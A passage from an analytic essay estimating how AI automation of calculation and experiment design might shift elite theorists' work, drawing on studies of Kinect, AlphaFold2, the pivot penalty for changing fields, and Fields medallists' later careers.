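The tenfold figure depends on the 90% figure, which Liang gives as an illustration, not a measurement. If insight takes up 5% of the work, the limit is twentyfold. The limit also applies only while insight proceeds at human speed. Liang notes that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of sequential insight in a few days.

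Liang thinks the most likely way for the argument to fail is that agents start learning during a project, as people do, and so need fewer and fewer instructions. Liang adds that automatic checking would also weaken the argument, because people would no longer have to inspect everything. Mathematics already has this kind of checking, and most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt each. Liang allowed for such an exception in March, but it now covers a large part of what mathematicians do.

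### Testing the candidates

These models are useful only if someone can identify which work AI does badly. The usual candidates are choosing problems, designing experiments, judging results, and getting access to equipment.

Calculation is no longer a scarce expert task. Kagan-Kans interviewed seven theoretical physicists and reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Another physicist posted that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of his PhD thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists behind the 50-problem test, told Kagan-Kans that they had more or less reached the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do. He does not plan a second version of the test. These views come from people who use AI heavily, and one of them, Andreas Karch, gets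 his subscription free from OpenAI, but the test results also support them.

Many people expected designing experiments to stay human work for longer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate good ideas from good programming, they had the model under test only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. They gave 24 human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the same coding agent and the same 40 hours on a single chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

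Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard. It was 2.3 times as efficient, so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, ignoring the time taken, have doubled only about every 15 months, so the models have mostly become faster at finding good solutions.

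The comparison left out some conditions of expert work. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many of them presumably would at work. Scoring usually took under ten minutes, while an experimental physicist may wait months for one result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance. It also overstates the model's weakness, because the experts it was measured against could see their scores.

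Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and most adjusted or combined known methods. None of the experts' submissions contained a new component either, so the result does not prove that invention still depends on people.

The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, a mistake that can lead a scientist to spend weeks building on random variation.

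People are not reliable judges either. Karch wrote one of the model answers that Astra showed to be wrong in the physics test, and he says Astra returns comments on nearly every old paper of his that he sends it. Finding a mistake in a finished argument seems easier for AI than judging the value of a noisy result.

**Choosing problems** is probably the part of research taste that matters most for elite researchers, but TasteVal does not measure it, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. The best evidence comes from mathematics. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI got its October results by giving its model about 4,000 open problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That is little enough compute to try every problem on a list of known ones, so nobody has to choose carefully among them.

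But mathematicians wrote the list over many decades. Finding a new question that other people will want answered is a different skill, and physics may need it more than mathematics does. Kagan-Kans describes the deepest questions in physics as so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them. In *The Invariants of Physics Research*, Georgescu (2026) counts the search for questions, free play, deep craft and social interaction among the lasting parts of a physicist's work. She argues that these are hard to automate because they depend on experience, community and time. She may be right, but people said similar things about experimental taste before anyone measured it.

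There is also a case for leaving the choice to people even if they are no better at it than AI. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks mathematicians spend too much time asking what will happen to mathematics and too little deciding what they want to happen. On this view, people should decide which mathematics is interesting because it is their subject. That role could survive any improvement in AI, but it is less clear that anyone would pay a premium for it.

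**Access to equipment.** DeBardeleben argues that choosing and judging will stay scarce even though both are largely reasoning and reasoning is assumed to become abundant. He says reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority of an institution that answers for a decision. In his example, AI agents propose ten thousand compositions for a new material and use simulations to cut them to forty. The laboratory picks six to make, and only two fit into the instrument schedule.

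Better agents do not lengthen that schedule. But theorists do not own the instruments, so this kind of scarcity mostly benefits the laboratories that do. A theorist can help decide which two materials to measure, but the value of that help depends on how well AI can make the same choice.

### How long each stays scarce

It is easiest to estimate when expertise in experimental design stops being scarce, at least in AI research with quick feedback, because the best model has already passed the experts there. If hiding the score halves Opus 5.5's efficiency, as it did Opus 5.0's, Opus 5.5 would be roughly level with experts who could see their scores. With efficiency doubling every three months, human experts' advantage on such tasks would last months at most. Fields with slow or expensive experiments give AI much less feedback to learn from, so the trend may not carry over to them.

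AI systems' failure to repeat runs before judging results may not last long either, since developers can train them to do it. Training them to judge a claim from a few ambiguous observations is harder, because there are few known outcomes to learn from. Equipment should stay scarce for years, since somebody has to build it. Nobody has a trend from which to predict how long skill at choosing problems will stay scarce.

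*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) does offer dates for whole fields. In its model, a laboratory combines its leader's judgement with execution by team members or AI, and a leader with twice the judgement directs twice as much execution. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, teams first grow, because execution costs less and each leader can take on more work. Later they shrink, because AI does most of the members' share. Fourie scores fields by the amount of physical work in their papers, as a rough guide to how much has to stay human. Number theory and theoretical computer science score zero, and organic chemistry scores above 0.9.

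In a field where no part of the execution requires humans, the median forecast has team size peaking in early 2027, or in mid-2028 after allowing for slow adoption. At the extreme, a team would shrink to one researcher directing machines. If adoption levels off at between 80% and 100% of the tasks that AI can do, team size peaks in only half of Fourie's simulations. Data on team sizes up to the end of 2025 show no detectable effect of AI.

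Fourie treats the leader's judgement as something AI does not supply, but TasteVal suggests that AI can already supply part of it. Fourie also suggests that people may learn judgement by doing the work AI is taking over. If so, fewer young researchers would acquire it, and today's leading theorists could remain scarce for lack of replacements.

Scarcity affects how much the 1,000 theorists gain by spending their freed time on their existing research. Suppose each divides a 50-hour week equally between ten tasks, quality again rises with the square root of the hours, and AI takes over one task at the old quality. That frees five hours, close to the previous section's main estimate. If research output is the product of the task qualities, a theorist who spreads the five hours over the other nine tasks raises it by 61%. If output is the sum of the qualities, the gain is about 5%. A theorist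 who spends the hours on AI safety or anything else gives up that gain. The gain is close to zero for theorists whose remaining work would not improve with more hours, for example because they are waiting for data or an AI proof has solved their main problem, so they have the least to lose by using the time for something new.

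## Checking against earlier automation of research tasks

New tools have automated parts of researchers' work before, and the researchers' later papers give some idea of how they responded. The two best cases are a game controller that took over much of the work in motion-sensing research in 2010 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold2. Both tools reached almost everyone at once, which makes their effects easier to separate from other changes.

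### The game controller

In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a sensor for its Xbox console that let people play games by moving their bodies. A week later a Spanish student released a free driver that let other machines read the sensor. Until then, engineers in motion sensing, a branch of computer vision, had written their own software to work out depth and movement from flat images, or had bought 3D cameras for $10,000 to $20,000 and written software to clean up the output. Kinect cost $150, and a novice could use its data without specialist coding.

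Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used a database of papers from the engineers' association IEEE to follow computer scientists and electrical engineers from four years before Kinect's launch to four years after. They studied 12,549 insiders, who had already published on motion sensing, and 9,590 outsiders, who first published on it after the launch.

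Furman and Teodoridis matched each group with other researchers who, from 2007 to 2010, had similar output and numbers of co-authors in each year and a similar spread of subjects. They also matched outsiders on closeness to motion sensing, judged by whether a researcher had written papers with an insider or an insider's co-author. They then compared how much the groups and their matches changed after the launch. The outsiders' output rose 57%, from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their matches' output fell from 1.09 to 1.02. After adjusting for career age and general trends, they estimated the difference at 65% for outsiders and 9% for insiders.

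To measure changes of subject, they used an algorithm that sorts each year's research into about 50 topics by grouping words that tend to appear together in the papers' abstracts. They counted how many topics a researcher covered in a year and how many were new since the year before, giving more weight to new topics that were further from the old ones.

| Change relative to matched researchers | Insiders | Outsiders | Outsiders, without their motion-sensing papers |
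|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics in a year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New topics since the year before | +7% | +66% | +22% |

The insiders' 7% amounts to about a quarter of a topic a year, a small enough shift that the pivot penalty probably affected them little. The more specialised they had been, the further they moved. The estimated shift for a researcher who had published only on motion sensing is 0.86 of a topic. One insider adapted computer-vision methods to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours. An outsider who had worked on sound waves began detecting seizures in infants from combined audio and video.

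### Why the outsiders gained most

Kinect gave outsiders a new skill without replacing any they already had. Insiders already had that skill, so Kinect saved them time but reduced the advantage they had gained from years of training. They also faced more competition. The share of authors new to the database who entered with a motion-sensing paper rose from about 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014.

Part of the gap, however, comes from how the study defines outsiders. The group includes only people who took up motion sensing, so anyone who bought a Kinect and gave up is missing. An engineer who won a large grant in 2011, for example, would probably publish more on every subject and also be more likely to try a new device, and matching on records from before 2011 can't correct for that. The 36% rise in papers on other subjects shows that not all the extra papers were about motion sensing, but a grant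 would raise that number too. The 65% is therefore best treated as an upper limit. The 9% is more reliable because the study identified insiders by what they had published before Kinect existed.

The main sample also includes only people who published both before and after the launch, so it leaves out any insider who gave up research because Kinect had made their skills redundant. Furman and Teodoridis report that their core results also hold for the full set of authors from 2007 to 2014. This makes a mass departure unlikely, though a small one might not show up in the averages.

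Elite researchers are hard to find in these data. The average insider published little more than one paper a year in the database. The study also excluded about 3,200 author profiles with over 50 papers in four years, because some of them probably combined several people with the same name. This may have removed some of the field's most productive researchers.

Kinect was also very cheap and famous, and the study can't fully separate the effects of price and fame from the effect of automation. Furman and Teodoridis argue that the price made little difference to insiders, whose laboratories were expensive anyway, but may have encouraged outsiders to experiment. This limitation matters less for a comparison with AI, because AI agents are also famous and can do a day's calculation for a few dollars.

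A bigger difference is that Kinect automated only one task, turning a scene into motion data. Insiders could then move on to deciding what to do with the data. AI agents may learn to do that next task as well, perhaps before researchers have settled into it.

### AlphaFold and the structural biologists

Working out a protein's structure by experiment takes years and costs about $100,000, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026). In July 2021 biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by AlphaFold2, and the number later passed 200 million.

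Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which biologists solved structures by experiment hardly changed. Structural biologists published as many papers as before, still in the best journals, and used the predictions to help with their experiments. A steady total could in principle hide departures balanced by new arrivals, but nothing suggests that the field emptied. (The later breakup of the team that built AlphaFold is a separate matter.)

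People outside structural biology again gained a tool. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. Kellogg Insight describes a group studying zebrafish reproduction that had identified a key protein but lacked the expertise to determine its structure. A predicted structure let the group plan its next experiments, and the work was published in *Cell*, a leading biology journal. Hill and Stein found no effect so far on early drug development, where many other steps are slow.

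The structural biologists did change which structures they worked on. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, linked 530,495 proteins to the public archive of experimental structures. Biologists deposited 41% more structures for proteins that AlphaFold2 could confidently predict in full, and 64% more counting only follow-up work on proteins already in the archive. They did not deposit more first structures of unsolved proteins, and the ones they did solve tended to be closer to known structures. Much of the extra work went into things AlphaFold2 does not supply, such as the other shapes a protein can take and how it binds to a drug. The Kinect insiders had similarly stayed near their field and moved on to what the tool could not do.

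The 41% rise is for well-predicted proteins relative to poorly predicted ones, so it is compatible with a total that hardly changed. If each group had 100 deposits before and they had 117 and 83 afterwards, the first group would be 41% ahead and the total would still be 200. Mohnen and Gans, however, interpret their result as an increase in activity as well as a change of direction.

Researchers still disagree about whether AlphaFold2 narrowed the focus of structural biology. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* tracks 245,396 experimental structures and finds that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release, mainly among studies that cite it. The paper compares the field with its own past, whereas Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another, so both findings could be right. AlphaFold2 may have slowed a drift towards familiar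 proteins while still drawing the most new work to the proteins it predicts best.

### Busier scientists, narrower science

The large study by Hao and colleagues, published in *Nature*, covers all kinds of AI methods in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Of its papers, 310,957, or less than 1%, used AI. Junior scientists who used AI published more, were cited more, and led their first project after an expected 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the rest. Their teams had about two junior members instead of nearly three. The advantages in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers, though Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI was the cause.

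The study measured the range of topics by using a language model to place every paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The range of a batch of papers is the distance from its centre to the paper furthest away. The 4.63% contraction is the gap between batches of papers that used AI and batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. It does not show how much science as a whole has narrowed, and because so few of the papers used AI, that effect has probably been much smaller.

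The main reason for the narrowing seems to be data. How much researchers used AI on a topic was strongly related to the amount of data available, and hardly at all to the topic's popularity or funding. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, told Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that it is fine for some people to work on data-rich topics, but if everyone does, they compete over smaller and smaller gains. He sees the narrowing as a feature of AI's recent history that funders could change by paying for new data and for work that AI cannot yet speed up.

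A tool can broaden individual researchers' work and still narrow their field. Imagine ten scientists who each work on a different topic. A new tool works well on three of those topics. Five of the other seven scientists drop their old topics, and each takes up two of those three. Those five now cover twice as many topics each, but the field covers only five. If they had each kept their old topic and added one of the popular ones, they would have broadened just as much, and the field would still cover ten. The effect on the field depends on what people give up, which a count of their new topics leaves out.

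The Kinect figures contain a mild version of this. Each outsider's range grew, but all 9,590 of them had added the same subject.

Citations in the *Nature* study follow a similar pattern. Papers that build on an AI paper cover a range 3.46% wider than those that build on other papers, but they cite one another 22% less. Many groups extend the same popular result in different directions without reading each other's work, and occasionally two of them do nearly the same thing. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds".

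*When AI Meets Science* (2026) also finds that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics and have more citations and more retractions. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) report a more positive result from over a million papers published since 2004. They rate a paper as creative if it is both novel and widely cited, and AI papers were between 5.5 and 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth. When scientists used existing AI as a tool, the novelty came mostly from combining known ideas in unusual ways. New concepts were more common when scientists modified the AI for their own problem. This result is compatible with the narrower range of topics, because papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still cover similar topics.

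*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses a simulation to test when AI makes a whole community better at solving problems. AI helped only when problems split easily into parts that people could tackle fairly independently and when scientists relied on AI moderately. Otherwise, scientists settled on the same approach too soon and did worse in the long run. A simulation cannot show how often real research meets those conditions, but a computer-checked proof that divides into separate lemmas seems more likely to meet them than the search for a new physical theory.

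The *Nature* results only partly apply to leading theorists. The study left out mathematics and computer science, and most of the AI in it was older machine learning that needs large datasets. Fengli Xu, another of its authors, told Brown that few people in an audience raise their hands when he asks whether AlphaFold would help their research. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80 to 90% say yes. Today's agents are more like the student, so they are useful on many more topics and may not draw researchers so strongly towards data-rich topics. In theoretical subjects, they might instead draw researchers towards problems with checkable answers.

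### New chores

In *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour*, Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues (2023) studied synthetic biology, where laboratories use robots and large datasets to engineer organisms. They used field observation, interviews and a survey. Scientists spent time checking, sharing and standardising data, and preparing, repairing and supervising the robots, even though people had expected the machines to take over the mundane work and leave scientists free to be creative.

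The University of Manchester's study summary, *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?*, separates two effects. "Amplification" means that the tasks automation generates take up more labour time, and "diversification" means that the kinds of task change. A biologist who used to move liquids between tubes by hand might now spend the day finding out why the robot has stopped and reformatting its results for a colleague's software, and very little of this work appears in a publication record.

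Kinect created few such chores because it needed hardly any adjustment, which may be one reason its users' output rose so clearly. Laboratory robots create a great many. AI agents are easy to start, but a theorist who runs several at once has to supervise them, much like the head of a small laboratory. The study doesn't estimate how many hours the added chores take, but it gives reason to distrust any estimate of freed time that counts the chores a tool removes and ignores the ones it creates.

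### A rule for experts and for newcomers

These cases suggest that when a tool automates part of an expert's speciality, the expert will stay, produce slightly more and move to the nearest task the tool cannot do. The most specialised experts will move furthest, though still not far. People who adopt a tool that supplies a skill from another field will make larger moves. They will usually add the new subject to their old one, as the Kinect outsiders did while also publishing more on everything else, and many will pick the same new subject.

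A leading theorist can be in both positions. AI takes over calculation, the theorist's own skill, and also supplies the programming that many theorists would need to run experiments on AI systems. Under the newcomer half of the rule, such theorists would try AI research part-time, probably on problems close to what they know, while continuing to work in their own subject.

We assume that the 1,000 theorists would have spent a tenth of their effort on new topics anyway, which equals the work of 100 full-time researchers. We also assume that effort rises in proportion to the number of new topics. This is a rough guess, since a topic can take a week or a year.

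- If they respond like the Kinect insiders (7% more), they add 7 full-time researchers' worth of effort on new topics.
- If they respond like the outsiders did outside motion sensing (22% more), they add 22.
- If they respond like the outsiders overall (66% more), they add 66, though the way the study picked its outsiders makes this figure too high.

The earlier assumption that a fifth of the freed time goes to something new gave 21, three times the insiders' figure. All of these figures cover any new topic, and most theorists will choose one close to their own field rather than AI.

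The rule holds only if the expert has a nearby task to move to. After Kinect, researchers could still work on what to do with motion data, and after AlphaFold2, they could still work on how proteins move and bind. Furman and Teodoridis note that researchers who work only in the automated area may become less productive or leave research entirely. If an AI has just proved a number theorist's central conjecture and most of the problems around it, that theorist is closer to this position than any of the Kinect insiders were. The theorist could move much further than a quarter of a topic.

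## Estimating what it costs a top researcher to change field

A number theorist who leaves for AI gives up years of technique and a reputation, and starts again among people who have trained language models for most of their careers. The theorist loses something compared with staying, which affects whether they move. They may also be less productive than established AI researchers, which affects how much the field gains. These two losses can change independently. If an AI proves the conjecture a theorist has worked on for twenty years, staying becomes less attractive, but the theorist knows no more about AI than before.

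The best measurements of what researchers lose by changing field come from biomedical grants, citations across all the sciences, and the careers of Fields medallists, but none covers people leaving mathematics or physics for AI.

### Paying biologists to change topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, awards grants in two ways. Scientists can propose any topic in open competitions, or answer a call for proposals on a topic for which the agency has set money aside. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how scientists weigh grant money against familiarity with a topic. If a scientist passes over a generous call on an unfamiliar topic and answers a smaller one close to their own work, the choice gives some idea of what changing topic would have cost them.

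The data cover 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one call. An algorithm compared each call with the scientist's earlier papers and gave the pair a high score when both often used the same rare terms. Scientists applied in about 5 of every 10,000 pairs.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a scientist's similarity to the topic raised the chance of applying by five to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money. But more money also attracts more rivals, which puts some scientists off. Holding the expected number of rivals fixed nearly doubles the estimated effect of money, and similarity then has three to six times the effect of money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists at the 80th percentile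 are still closer to the topic than most of their colleagues, so interest drops quickly as similarity falls.

A standard deviation is also a small move. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a closer next project than average, and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be about average. Those two projects are roughly one standard deviation apart, though both involve vaccinating monkeys. Number theory is much further from AI than that, too far to extend the estimates in a straight line.

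Comparing award sizes is another way to estimate the cost. If changing topic were free, scientists would apply to whichever competition paid better until the expected payoffs were equal, so a lasting gap in pay suggests a cost of entry. When the same scientist won both kinds of grant, the targeted one was about 12 to 22% larger. This premium is modest, but most of the scientists who received it probably had to change topic only slightly.

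These sums don't measure the cost of moving a theorist, who needs little beyond computing power. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, and single instruments often cost more than $100,000. NIH grants also differ from an AI company's offer because they pay for research, while the company can offer the researcher a salary.

Myers found signs that targeted calls attract more productive scientists than open competitions do, although they might be expected to attract weaker scientists who struggle in open competitions. Applicants to both had published about the same number of papers as first or last author beforehand, but afterwards the targeted group published 10.3 on average and the open group 9.0. Myers concluded that the greater productivity of scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than make up for the extra cost.

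In one set of estimates, winning a targeted grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by 16%, compared with 8% for an open grant. After adjusting for the applicants' records, the figures are 9% and 8%, which suggests that much of the difference came from who applied. The data are too noisy to establish a difference with or without the adjustment. Still, the theorists who choose to move to AI may not be typical of the 1,000, so an average penalty could be too pessimistic for them.

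### The pivot penalty

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2022) measured how well papers do when their authors move away from earlier work. The detailed results below come from this draft, which covered 37 million papers and 1.8 million patents, with data up to 2020. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

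The size of a pivot depends on which journals a paper cites. For each author, Hill and colleagues list how often the new paper cites each journal and how often the author's papers from the previous three years did. Then:

pivot = 1 − (new list · old list) ÷ (length of new list × length of old list)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose a physicist's recent papers cite journal A three times and journal B four times, and the new paper cites A three times and journal C four times. With citations listed in the order A, B, C, the lists are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4). Their dot product is 9, and each list has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the pivot is 1 − 9/(5 × 5) = 0.64. This is close to the median of 0.60 for papers in 2020 on subjects other than COVID-19. A physicist whose first AI paper cites only journals that their recent papers did not cite scores 1, a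 full pivot.

A paper counts as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. The share of high-impact papers was 7.4% among those with the smallest pivots and 2.2% among those with the largest. The drop is smaller for patents, for which Hill and colleagues used technology codes instead of journals, and for two measures of practical value.

| Measure | Largest pivots as a fraction of smallest |
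|---|---|
| Share of papers in the top 5% by citations | 0.30 |
| Share of patents in the top 5% by citations | 0.48 |
| Chance that a later patent cites the paper | 0.57 |
| Market value of the patent, judged by the company's share price | 0.71 |

The penalty appeared in 93% of 154 scientific fields and has grown steeper over five decades. Being unknown to the new audience explains at most part of it, because the penalty was still about 72% as steep among papers the same person published in the same journal in the same year. Rare successes don't make up for the failures either, because papers with large pivots were even scarcer among the top 1% and the top 0.1%.

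The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of whether urgent demand could cancel the penalty. By May 2020 it was the subject of 4.5% of all new papers, and in all 154 fields the scientists who wrote COVID papers had moved unusually far. Their median pivot was 0.82. The papers were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by the past record of the journals that accepted them. At any given distance, COVID papers got into better journals than other papers. But COVID papers with larger pivots did worse, and the 45% with the largest pivots did worse on average than non-COVID papers with pivots at or below the median.

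AI research is also in great demand, so newcomers may find readers more easily than their expertise justifies. But those COVID papers are a harsh comparison, because scientists wrote them within months, while a theorist who moves to AI can take a year to learn the subject.

The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, commissioned a review of the working paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the paper's data but thought it had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want might explain part of the penalty, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

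Timing may be the most serious problem in estimating the value of a move. A newcomer's paper may be cited late, although this should affect the *Nature* version, which stops at 2015, less than the draft. The three-year comparison creates another timing problem. Suppose a physicist moves to AI, writes two poor papers while learning and then writes an excellent one in the fourth year. By then the physicist's recent papers are all about AI, so the excellent paper counts as a small pivot, while the two poor ones count against pivoting. Hill and colleagues found similar results when they compared each paper with all of an author's earlier work, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The penalty is therefore best read as a measure of the first years after a move.

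Counting citations to the mover's own papers also leaves out what the mover teaches other people. And researchers sometimes leave a field because they have few productive problems left there, in which case the papers they would have written by staying might have drawn few citations too.

### What Fields medallists did with their freedom

*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) has the closest evidence on elite researchers who are free to choose. It compares 47 winners of the Fields Medal with 43 "contenders", mathematicians who had won other major prizes and whose early work was widely cited. Which group someone ends up in is partly luck, because the medal is awarded every four years and has an age limit. The probabilist Oded Schramm missed that limit by about three weeks in 2002.

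Until the year of the medal, both groups published three to four papers a year. Afterwards the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. Their papers also drew fewer citations, and their chance of ranking in the top 0.5% by citations per paper in a given year fell by about 16 percentage points relative to the contenders'.

The medallists had started to work in unfamiliar fields. Borjas and Doran sorted papers into 73 fields and called a field unfamiliar if it lay outside a mathematician's two main early fields and the 15 fields most closely related to each. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were in unfamiliar fields. Afterwards, the share rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists.

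A paper in an unfamiliar field took an extra 0.16 to 0.23 years, or about two to three months. This explains about half of the fall in output:

- The medal raised the share of papers in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points. At four papers a year, that is 0.6 extra unfamiliar papers.
- At about 0.2 extra years each, those papers use up 0.12 years, or 12% of the medallist's time.

Borjas and Doran suggest that some of the remaining fall may come from medallists taking more leisure.

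The moves may have been worthwhile despite the lower output. Stephen Smale won the medal partly for proving a version of the Poincaré conjecture in higher dimensions, then turned to oscillators, an elementary topic in physics, and helped build the mathematics of chaos theory. David Mumford moved from pure mathematics to computer vision, and René Thom developed catastrophe theory. These are famous successes, and the average medallist's later papers did worse. But the citation data come from a limited set of journals centred on mathematics, so they may understate the influence of papers that mattered to biologists or engineers.

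The medallists accepted slower work when they could have stayed in the fields where they were best. Losing some output seems to do little to deter people whose reputation is already safe. If the 1,000 theorists responded to AI as strongly as these mathematicians did to the medal, the share of their papers in unfamiliar fields would rise by 16 to 21 percentage points. That is very roughly the work of 160 to 210 people, far more than the 7 to 66 suggested by the response to Kinect.

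Researchers may move less after automation than medallists did after winning, because a medal brings job offers and prestige, while an agent that does calculations brings no new security. But a medal leaves the winner's old problems intact, so a theorist who has just lost a main problem to AI may still move as far as the medallists did.

### Short moves, long careers

When a whole field changes, most researchers try to adapt with as little new learning as possible. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) compares the papers 2,195 high-energy physicists wrote from 2000 to 2009 with those they wrote from 2015 to 2019. In between, experiments at the Large Hadron Collider had found nothing beyond what existing theory predicted, and new astronomical data had become available. Physicists moved into dark matter from neighbouring areas such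 as neutrino physics, and many string theorists turned to black holes and related problems. Gautheron found that the amount physicists would have to learn influenced these moves, so they went where they could reuse what they knew.

Physicists whose collaborators had varied expertise changed their research more, and collaborators mattered most for moves between distant areas. Those with large networks or stable jobs changed less. Leading theorists often have both, so this finding appears to conflict with the record of the Fields medallists. One possible explanation is that physicists without permanent jobs have to follow the openings, while tenured ones can ignore them unless something, such as a medal, makes them want a change. The study also left out everyone who quit high-energy physics, so it can't show who would leave for AI.

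Senior researchers may lose less by changing field. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, researchers who were one standard deviation more specialised received about 25% more citations per paper, but this reward shrank as they published more and their careers went on. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* shows that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than average in their first 12 years, and more than average later. This may be partly because senior scientists have students and co-authors who do some of the learning. Hill and colleagues nevertheless found a pivot penalty at every career stage and level of productivity, so experience probably reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

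### Does AI make it easier to switch?

Hill and colleagues also found that papers with large pivots contain more unusual combinations of earlier work than other papers. But these papers build less on the conventional combinations that most successful papers start from, which means that newcomers don't know the standard material.

Language models can supply a great deal of a field's standard material. A number theorist moving into machine learning can ask an agent which earlier methods a new one has to beat, have it write the training code, and find out in an afternoon whether someone has already tried the idea. Outsiders to motion sensing published more once Kinect supplied a skill they lacked. AI may even supply some judgment about experiments, since Claude Opus 5.5 designed them more efficiently than the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test.

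But established AI researchers have the same agents, so AI raises a newcomer's *relative* productivity only if it takes over the work at which the newcomer is furthest behind. Suppose an established researcher needs 20 days to get a result, ten for technical work and ten for judging what to try and what to believe. A newcomer needs 45 days, so the newcomer's relative productivity is 20/45, or 0.44. Now suppose AI takes over all the technical work for both of them.

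- If the newcomer was slow mainly at technical work (30 days, plus 15 for judgement), the remaining times are 15 days and 10 days, and the ratio rises to 0.67.
- If the newcomer was slow mainly at judgement (30 days, plus 15 for technical work), the remaining times are 30 days and 10 days, and the ratio falls to 0.33.

Many theorists have never trained a large model, and agents can help with that. Theorists also have little experience of which experimental results to distrust. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check a result. An AI researcher might notice the omission, but a number theorist working alone with the model might publish a result that was only noise.

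It is also discouraging that the penalty for changing field grew steeper over decades when online search and free software made technical knowledge much easier to get. But fields became deeper and more specialised in those decades, so the penalty might have grown even faster without those tools.

AI will probably help theorists most in the parts of AI research that resemble their old work, such as proving properties of algorithms, where a computer can check the result. It will probably help less with interpreting messy experiments. If AI eventually supplies the judgement as well, newcomers will catch up with established researchers, but partly because neither group will add much to what AI can do alone.

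### A discount for the 1,000 theorists

This estimate assumes that 100 of the 1,000 theorists leave their fields completely, and that each is half as productive as an established researcher for the first three years and equally productive after that. The table shows how many effective researchers this adds across all destinations as starting productivity varies from 0.25 to 1.

| Productivity in the first three years | Effective researchers in those years | Average over five years | Average over ten years |
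|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 55 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 85 | 93 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The most optimistic assumption gives four times as many effective researchers as the most pessimistic over three years, but only about 1.3 times as many over ten. The discount therefore matters most to someone who expects the important work on AI to happen soon.

The evidence gives a rough check on the figure of one half. A mathematician who publishes four papers a year finishes one every 0.25 years. Adding the 0.16 to 0.23 years that Borjas and Doran found for unfamiliar fields cuts output to between 52 and 61% of the usual rate, say 56%. The pivot penalty then reduces the value of each paper. Using the range in the earlier table, from 0.30 for highly cited papers to 0.71 for the market value of patents:

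0.56 × 0.30 ≈ 0.17 and 0.56 × 0.71 ≈ 0.40

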